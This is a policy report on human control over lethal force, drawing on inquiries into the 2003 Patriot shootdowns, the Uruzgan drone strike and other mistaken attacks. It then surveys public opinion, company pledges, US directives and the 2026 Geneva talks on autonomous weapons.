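Almost no wrongful shots by armed ground robots are on record. SWORDS probably never fired at anyone in Iraq, and Ukrainian units mostly publicise their successes. However, investigators have examined several mistaken attacks in which people used other weapons, knowing that their decision could kill.

### One minute to judge a radar symbol

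On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. They checked it with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that sends out a signal and gets an automatic reply from friendly aircraft. The Tornado did not reply, and the crew fired after having about one minute to decide.

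By the British account, then, a human was in the loop. Four things could have told the crew that the symbol was wrong.

| Possible correction | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF reply | Its IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the aircrew did not know |
| An unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| The battalion headquarters' wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, leaving only a radio relay through another battery |
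| More time to watch the flight path | The crew fired before the path changed |

The simplest of these checks was to wait. The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the symbol had been correct, waiting might have killed them. Colin Angle's "shoot second" argument therefore offers little help to a crew who believe a missile is about to hit them.

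US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, but considered the rules one of the causes. It also criticised the software's settings, which engineers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. This made the settings broad enough to match a descending Tornado. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

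American investigators were harsher about training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the Army's board of inquiry as calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to so low a standard. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, found that earlier tests had revealed the software's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but that the Army had not taught crews about it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed for situational awareness had "atrophied".

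The crews also had to find very few missiles among many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would produce about eight false alarms, nearly as many as the real missiles, and a crew that fired at every missile symbol would be wrong almost half the time. US Patriot units actually fired on eleven occasions and hit friendly aircraft on two of them, or 18 percent.

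A robot operator has some advantages over this crew. She sees video instead of a symbol, she usually isn't the target, and a man on foot gives her more time than a missile does. The problem with the settings applies more directly to robots. A manufacturer that wants to sell one robot to many armies has a reason to train its "armed person" detector on every sort of long weapon, and broadening that category means more brooms and farm tools will fit it.

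### A precaution that fired the missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker, searching for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

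Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the Navy jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also mistook the jet for a missile. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they had found the same hostile missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

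In both accounts, the command centre gave an order and missiles followed, but the accounts differ on whether the person giving the order meant to fire. Hawley's account seems more informative, because the official summary doesn't explain how anyone confused a jet with a much faster missile. His account also helps explain the official one, since a summary could easily describe an order that caused a launch as an order to launch.

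If Hawley is right, the standby arrangement met the usual definition of a human in the loop, because the system could not fire until a person acted. But that action let the launcher fire at whatever the software was tracking, and the person who ordered it didn't know it would. Nearly the same problem can arise with an armed robot, so taking off the safety catch to be ready must not also approve the target the software is tracking. SWORDS had the safer design, with one sequence to arm the gun and a further step to fire it.

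In the official account, the fault was false corroboration. The batteries and the command centre seemed to be three separate sources, but once the first report was in circulation, each new one was less of an independent check. An army has the same problem if it puts two operators on one robot feed and the second can hear what the first has decided.

The Army board wanted the tactical director reprimanded for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

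The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. They launched no more missiles in that phase of the war. This is the clearest sign in these inquiries of a human decision preventing mistaken shots, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get permission, and that, luckily, no more came. The restriction protected pilots by largely taking Patriot out of action. Commanders using armed robots against infantry would rarely face such a hard choice.

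The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but by 2017 Hawley doubted that people could provide it. He wrote that developers and users claimed to have "positive human control" even if that meant little more than a "warm body" at the console, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and supervising a row of sentry robots would be similar.

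The problem has also continued since the Patriot cases of 2003. An escort ship of the carrier *Truman* shot down one of the carrier's own jets during a deployment in 2024 and 2025, as reported in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

### Hours of video over Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters destroyed a convoy of three vehicles carrying civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, partly because of what the crew of a Predator drone had reported. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had little time and no picture of their targets, the drone crew had hours of video and worked from an air base in Nevada, out of reach of enemy fire. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

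US special forces and Afghan soldiers were fighting near the village of Khod. The drone crew spotted the vehicles on a main road about seven miles away, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that an AC-130 gunship was also overhead before dawn, but at 5:31 a.m. its commander warned that it was at the limit of its fuel and could stay only five more minutes unless it had a fire mission. The drone continued to monitor the vehicles.

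Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the US Army. His findings show the job going wrong at several points.

Before the strike, someone watching noticed two children among the vehicles, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. More detailed video might have revealed other passengers, but the evidence already on the screen should have raised serious doubt.

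The crew then wrongly concluded that insurgents were rushing to attack the troops. *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*, in The Spokesman-Review, quotes McHale as saying that they "ignored or downplayed" information that suggested otherwise. In Endsley's terms, this was a failure of comprehension that led to a false projection of what the convoy was about to do. Once people expect an attack, three vehicles driving together look like an attacking force, and they misread further video in the same way.

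McHale called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also found that poorly functioning command posts had not given the ground commander the evidence and analysis he needed. CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* reported that the commander ordered the strike based on the crew's false information and other commanders' flawed analysis. Helicopter crews then fired missiles and rockets into the convoy.

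At least four groups could have stopped this attack: the drone crew, the command posts, the ground commander and the helicopter crews. If each had independently caught half of all mistakes, only one in sixteen would have got past all four. But the other groups relied heavily on the drone crew's account of the video, so together they offered much less protection than four independent checks would have.

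There was probably time for a better check, whereas the Patriot crew had only a minute to decide. A vehicle averaging 20 miles an hour takes about 20 minutes to cover seven miles, and the troops would have had some warning before it arrived.

Uruzgan is the most relevant of these cases to armed robots. Angle argued that an operator who is out of danger can look again and wait. The Predator crew were out of danger and could watch for hours, yet their reports still led to an attack on civilians. But they were worried about the soldiers on the ground, and a robot operator whose own infantry are in the next street will have the same worry.

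The robot operator differs in that she may both see the target and fire, so her doubts can't get lost as a command post relays them to someone else. Her robot can also get much closer than a drone. If she sees a child beside the target, she can refuse to fire without persuading anyone. The danger is that nobody can correct her if she makes up her mind too early.

Software might have helped in Uruzgan by listing every sign that contradicted the crew's conclusion and sending the list directly to the ground commander. That would have addressed the communication failure, but it might not have changed the crew's minds, because they had already discounted contrary evidence. Nothing in the investigation suggests that an autonomous weapon would have recognised the passengers as civilians.

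The official response was mainly to discipline individuals. Officers received letters of reprimand, which usually end a career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). But McHale also faulted training and the command posts, and the newspaper noted that his investigation gave rare attention to the military's reliance on drones for live intelligence. A reprimand can establish who was responsible, but it cannot make the next crew's reports more accurate unless the army also changes how crews work.

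### From a wrong order to a case for human judgement

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan and once ordered his men to fire on the wrong place. He thinks this is a reason to keep people in charge of such decisions. Ramos (2026) writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that in August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. They had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

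Ramos authorised them to shoot. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. He had air support, radios, elite soldiers and decades of doctrine behind him, and he was still wrong. Good equipment and training do not make human decisions safe.
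2. Software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, so commanders should have such help.
3. Deciding whom to shoot is another matter. Autonomous weapons may work in the sky or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. In a street, a figure at an upstairs window may be hanging up laundry or preparing to fire, and soldiers have to infer which from the context and the person's behaviour.
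4. Software compares pixels with patterns that it has learned and produces probabilities. It doesn't understand intentions, and more data and computing power won't solve this.
5. A person should therefore make the decision, with a machine to inform it.

His experience supports the first two steps. The case against autonomous weapons depends on the third and fourth, which the mistake in Khowst doesn't test. If anything, it fits them poorly, because the Rangers who were hit were on his own side. The crucial question was where everybody was, not whether a stranger intended to fight. A device that reliably reported each Ranger's position might have helped more than anyone's insight into human behaviour.

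Such devices fail too, as the Tornado's IFF did. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as the Board had expected from training exercises. A soldier whose beacon has a flat battery would not be recognized as friendly. In that case Ramos can fairly say that somebody has to consider why the expected signal is missing, though the Patriot crew were also supposed to do that.

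Ramos also meets the responsibility argument's requirement that an identifiable person be responsible for the decision. His readiness to accept responsibility is admirable, but it came after the shots and did not protect the two Rangers. Anyone who wants a human to decide because it protects people, and not only because it makes blame fair, needs evidence that people judge intentions better than machines do in similar situations.

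A remote operator would not share all of Ramos's difficulties. She could work in shifts, without a climb beforehand and without anyone shooting at her. But several reports that agree and are all wrong could mislead her just as easily. Ramos trusted his snipers and machine gunners, as a commander normally should. It might have helped to ask each of them what he had seen himself before telling him what the others thought.

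### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026 two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had broken its duty to take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and said the failure "went beyond negligence".

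The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March but had not released the report when the article appeared. Without that report, there is no sound basis for judging how much any software, including AI, contributed to the mistake.

The UN finding concerns verification before the attack, so it is little evidence of how a robot operator handles a trigger. But it is relevant to Cummings's proposal that a senior person should approve the target in advance, because early approval protects civilians only if someone verifies the target.

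### The shots that nobody took

Inquiries start from a death or a serious injury. When a person recognizes a false alarm and declines to fire, no inquiry follows. A collection of inquiries therefore includes many human failures but almost none of the successes.

The Defense Science Board estimated that, with 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, there were millions of occasions on which a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft. Two false alarms ended in shootdowns, but nobody has published how often the software wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held their fire. Without that number, it is impossible to calculate how reliably crews caught these errors.

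| False alarms that crews rejected (invented) | False alarms that ended in a shootdown | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 198 | 2 | 99% |

The two inquiries could have reached the same findings in every row of the table, even though the human check was worthless in the first row and removing it in the last would have led to the loss of up to 198 more aircraft.

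The Register (2004) describes one shot that may have been withheld. It quotes a witness who remembered a technical representative from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting through the door and shouting "Don't shoot!" If he stopped a launch, he may have saved an aircraft, though he knew the equipment and was not part of the crew. One anecdote isn't enough to show how often this happened.

Some of the missing evidence would count against people. Some wrongful killings never lead to an inquiry because nobody discovers the mistake. The first official statement on Uruzgan, ISAF Joint Command's *Strike under investigation in Uruzgan* (2010), described the targets as "suspected insurgents" but also reported that troops had gone to the scene and found women and children. If nobody had gone, the records might still list the dead as insurgents. Investigators may also overlook the opposite error,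 in which an operator wrongly holds her fire and an enemy later kills a soldier, because they will probably blame the enemy for that death.

Even a thorough inquiry has trouble measuring how much each cause contributed. The British board listed the Patriot's broad settings as a contributory factor, and they very likely were. But thousands of flights passed safely during the same war, and the board could not rerun the war with tighter settings to see how many accidents that would have prevented. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time.

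An army could get better evidence by recording every shot that a robot's software proposes, along with the video, the operator's answer and her reason. Independent reviewers could then check a random sample of both approvals and refusals. If she refused 60 proposals out of 1,000 and the reviewers found that 45 of the 60 people were civilians, the army would know that her refusals had prevented 45 shots at civilians. The reviewers would have to examine the other 940 proposals just as carefully to find out which shots she had wrongly approved.

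Some cases would remain unclear, because a man the operator spared may have disappeared, and a man the operator killed cannot explain what he was doing. Armies would also need a reason to keep the log honestly. Ukrainian units earn points towards equipment for successful missions, but an operator who rightly withholds a shot has no obvious success to report.

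## Opinion surveys and official rules

Armies publish some of their rules, though few would publish a log of the shots their operators approved and refused. Pollsters can ask the public what rules it would accept. Public opinion has a small role in the law of war, which refers to "the public conscience" for cases that no treaty covers. Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that widespread public dislike of these weapons helps to make them unlawful.

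### Six uses of military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out in January 2026. It covered 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The researchers chose uses that differed in lethality and in how much they left to the machine.

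| How much the machine does | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Works with a human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts autonomously | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

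In every country, people gave the non-lethal uses higher average ratings than the lethal ones. The gap was wide in Europe and narrower in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine did more, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Most people therefore seem to share some of Joseph Dyer's unease about machines that decide to kill.

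Their unease did not amount to rejection, however. The average rating for the autonomous lethal system fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was slightly below, at 3.89. The midpoint is 4, though the paper once gives it as 3.5, apparently by mistake.

An average near 4 could mean that nearly everyone is undecided, or that half the country answered 2 and the other half 6. A government deciding whether to field such a weapon would face very different politics in the two cases.

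The wording also makes the autonomous system sound fairly safe. Respondents read about a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", so they could assume that it identifies its targets correctly. They were not asked about a machine that has to distinguish weapons from harmless objects. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a question about an offensive weapon would probably have met more principled opposition.

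The survey also does not isolate how much respondents value a person's approval. Its lethal "human in the loop" item describes AI that suggests attack options, but does not mention anyone approving the shot. The autonomous item also describes destruction instead of advice and defence instead of attack, so the two items differ in more than human control. An experiment could measure the value of approval by describing the same armed robot to everyone and telling only half of them that an operator must approve each shot.

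### Why people gave the answers they did

The researchers also compared people's general views with their average support for all six uses of military AI. The best predictor of support was how much people expected AI to benefit society. People who rated AI's benefits two points higher supported military AI about 0.9 points more. Those who were two points more willing to use military force supported military AI about a third of a point more.

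The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions barely predicted overall support. It did predict lower ratings for the autonomous lethal system, but even there, hopes for AI had an association about four times as strong. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the "killer robots" argument affects opinion of that use but has little influence on opinion of the others.

That reading is reasonable, but a belief can be very common and still be a weak predictor of other answers. If 95 people in 100 firmly agreed that machines must never decide to kill, their agreement could not explain why they differed about satellite images. To learn how many people hold the principle, one has to look at how they answered the question about it.

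People who thought AI was riskier gave military AI slightly more support, although the researchers had predicted less. The researchers suggest that these people may fear falling behind rival countries, or that people who see AI as powerful tend to see both its dangers and its uses. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. That would also help to explain why people with more confidence in international rules gave military AI more support, again contrary to the prediction. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but if the last one is right, the study also overstates the link between hopes for AI and support for military AI.

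Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest. But the survey left out several countries whose people have had the most reason to think about the subject, including Ukraine, Russia, Israel and South Korea.

### Wording, context and who is asked

An earlier Ipsos poll, conducted in 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found much more hostility. Across 26 countries, 61 percent of respondents opposed weapons that would independently select and attack targets without human intervention. Nobody can tell whether opinion softened between 2018 and 2026, because the two polls asked such different questions. The 2018 poll asked about a controversial class of weapon by name, while the 2026 poll asked about a defence against an enemy.

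Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft experiments, tested how context affects Americans' views of autonomous weapons in a 2016 study. Support for developing the weapons rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and support for using them rose much more when this would protect American troops. A poll that mentions neither foreign development nor troop protection will therefore find more opposition than one that mentions both.

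The opposition can still be sincere. Some people object however well the machine performs, while others are concerned with who will die. Jungherr and colleagues cite recent work by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey that finds both kinds of objection, but Jungherr and colleagues' own questions measured only the first. A better survey would give people numbers, such as ten wrongful shootings by remote operators against four by a machine, and see how many would still insist on the operator. Repeating the question with two against one, or a hundred against one, would show how much importance each person places on having a human operator.

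Surveys of specialists are older and less complete. In the 2000s, Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks machines might behave better than soldiers, ran an online survey of the public, military personnel, policymakers and robotics researchers. Acceptance fell as control moved from the person to the robot. This agrees with the nine-country result, although people who volunteer for a survey about armed robots may not be typical of their professions.

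In 2019 a team led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang surveyed about 500 people who had published at leading AI conferences. More than half strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but opposition to work on military logistics was far weaker. These respondents know how such software fails, so their doubts about its accuracy carry some weight, but they have no special knowledge of what an infantry platoon needs or whether a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim. The survey also predates the spread of chatbots and the full-scale war in Ukraine.

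An officer who accepts autonomous weapons in general may still refuse to walk in front of one. Surveys of officers would therefore be most useful if they covered what officers would do with a robot that fires by itself, and whether they would obey an order to switch it on near their own troops.

### What companies have promised

In August 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, announced that it would not build armed robots that take humans out of the loop. It kept its military customers, so its position was close to iRobot's, but Clearpath made a public pledge and supported a ban. In 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics firms in a broader promise not to arm their general-purpose robots at all.

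Such a pledge does not bind the firm's customers, as the Dallas killing showed, and the firm can withdraw it. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025.

A company that supplies AI software is in a somewhat stronger position to limit how its product is used than one that sells a tracked vehicle, because it can write limits into its terms and train its software to refuse some requests. The Pentagon has resisted such limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, the two fell out because Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision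 to use force.

The first of those points could stop applying when the software improves, but the second could still apply however good the software gets, as Dyer's objection would. Bloomberg mostly paraphrases Anthropic's position, though, so it's unclear from the article whether Anthropic meant the second point as a permanent principle.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who may set the rule than about who should decide to fire. A military can fairly object to depending on a supplier that can change its terms in the middle of a war, much as Ukraine's operators depend on Starlink. But a company has good reason not to supply a tool for a job it believes the tool can't do, and the maker usually knows more than the customer about how its software fails.

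### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often describe it as requiring one.

In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgement varies with the weapon, the target and the surroundings, and need not involve manual control. A commander who decides where, when and why to switch on an automatic gun may have exercised enough judgement. This position is close to that of DiNapoli, the Army lawyer who allows control to come from testing or supervision, and far from that of Asaro's organisation, which wants someone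 to think about each attack.

The directive is stricter about procedure. It requires:

- realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts and tries to deceive the weapon;
- a design that finishes an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator for instructions;
- controls that trained operators can understand, with clear ways to switch the weapon's functions on and off;
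- for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development starts and again before the weapon goes into service.

How much review a ground robot needs depends on what its software may shoot at.

| What the robot does | Special senior review |
|---|---|
| Aims at a person whom the operator has selected | Not required |
| Fires by itself, under supervision, at drones or rockets attacking a base or vehicle | Not required |
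| Selects and fires at people by itself | Required twice, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for an urgent military need |

The directive treats machines that choose people as targets differently from those that choose objects, the distinction that the Phalanx gun and the robots of Dobropillya suggest. Approval is harder to get for machines that target people, but officials may still grant it. If they do, nobody has to approve individual shots at people.

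These rules leave a great deal to the judgment of the people who apply them. "Appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Even the term "autonomous weapons" is still disputed, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Vagueness is useful because a single rule has to cover both a ship's missile defence and a robot in a corridor, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that an official broke the rule.

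The United States made a much plainer promise about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, it committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use these weapons.

The government can make a plain promise about nuclear weapons because a launch is a single decision for one person, and nobody wants it to happen faster than that person can think. An army in a firefight makes thousands of smaller decisions. The nuclear promise also covers the information on which the president acts, which matters because a false report can mislead whoever decides, as it did in Uruzgan.

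### Washington's changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure American forces use to choose what to attack. It did not announce the change, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters saw the new text and described it in June.

A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which this report calls "on the loop". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's enemies may require completely autonomous systems.

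This is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, says that commanders remain responsible for what their forces do, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them. Still, doctrine shapes what officers train for and what they ask industry to build. An army that expects its people to become monitors has less reason to pay for systems that give them time and a clear view before each shot.

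Under the doctrine, AI is also expected to compare information from several sources before an attack, which could prevent some mistakes. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might check a proposed target against public maps and refer anything odd to a person. Such a check might have caught the wrong address in Belgrade. But software that counts sources can treat three copies of one false report as three confirmations, the same error the Patriot command centre made in 2003.

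On 5 June President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as resting on four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the assurance pillar, AI should be reliable, "steerable and controllable", but a weapon could meet that description and still fire without human approval.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until the start of September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced or amended Directive 3000.09. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the directive is unchanged, because the targeting doctrine had been in force for about two months before the press learned of it.

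The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own rules into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements meant to make it more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to give operators adequate information and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would write the existing reviews into law and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

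None of the listed requirements puts a person in the loop for ordinary weapons. A gun that fires after a countdown unless the operator vetoes the shot could satisfy them all. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

The most valuable part of the draft may be the central record it would create of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which the Patriot inquiries lacked. But testing is the job of an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. If Congress passed the rules and accepted the cut, that office would have to run more tests with far fewer people.

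A committee's draft has no legal force until both houses of Congress agree on a text and the president signs it, and lawmakers often change or remove clauses before then. Until it becomes law, only the Pentagon's own directive requires the reviews, and the Pentagon can change them itself.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Senate committee also proposed a command for robots and autonomous systems. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced one, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is meant to speed up the adoption of robots across all the services by letting operators, engineers and companies improve them together in rapid cycles. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the command.

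Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team's leaders sent out their timetable on 30 November. The services were to get instructions on new robotics careers by 4 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers were due by the end of that month, and the Pentagon planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should start work by 1 October 2027. It needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

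The command's approved mission, as worded in the memo, concerns building cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", and does not specify who fires. That does not imply autonomous firing, since Ukraine has built a large robot force while people still choose the targets. But an organisation that measures itself by numbers and cost will notice the expense of an operator more readily than the harm a mistake could do.

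The new careers may matter more to human control than the command itself. A specialist who spends years with one kind of robot could learn to tell when its labels are wrong, if the services teach her how the software fails. The Army had not taught its Patriot crews this.

### Britain's position

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it opposes AI-enabled weapons that would operate without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life. Like the American phrase, this wording allows people to be involved before the weapon is switched on. A careful design team and a well-informed commander might satisfy the policy without anyone approving a shot.

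At the Geneva talks in November 2026, Britain was among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement to a new law, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian. Some delegates thought the existing law of war was sufficient. A government can refuse to be bound by an international rule and still keep a strict national one, so Britain's position on a treaty does not settle what its own forces may do.

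### The Geneva conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. After more than ten years of discussion, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

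The experts' last round of talks, in September, was already difficult, with American and Russian opposition raising doubts about the outcome (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). RBC-Ukraine reported that the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

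That deletion is the closest the talks came to the subject of this report, and it fits poorly with the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. There is a respectable reason for the deletion, since a general duty to check every target could outlaw the automatic modes of Patriot and of the guns that protect ships. But the drafters could have met that concern by limiting the duty to attacks on people.

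When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Delegates had to continue informally, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Russia later demanded changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons.

In the early hours of 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that they chose this wording because Russia would not accept "negotiate". Løvold campaigns for a treaty and calls the result a setback, but other accounts agree on the substance. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), the expert group may develop the text and recommend its legal force,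 which could be that of a binding protocol.

| Party | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Russia | No binding rules, and no mandate to "negotiate" |
| United States | No binding treaty, and up to five years for any negotiation |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on a treaty, to finish within a year |
| France | A mixture of binding and non-binding provisions |
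| The Red Cross | A binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest |

Russia and the United States were the two main opponents, but diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately dragged out the discussion, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. American delegates said that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met. The United States seems willing to talk about human control as long as the result doesn't restrict what it can do.

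A large majority supported a treaty, with more than 100 countries pressing for new law. RBC-Ukraine lists China, Iran and Ukraine among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine depends on armed robots more than any other country, but it would lose little from a rule that protects the way its operators already work, and it would gain if Russia obeyed the same rule.

The International Committee of the Red Cross worries most about weapons whose effects nobody can predict. It regretted that the conference had failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and pointed out that 163 states in a United Nations committee had called for negotiations a month earlier (ICRC, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also described it as a glass half full or half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times'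 *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

I think the pessimistic view is closer to the truth. The new mandate requires members to produce a text rather than just exchange opinions again, but they still need consensus to adopt it. The agreement gives Russia and the United States no new reason to accept in 2028 what they refused in 2026.

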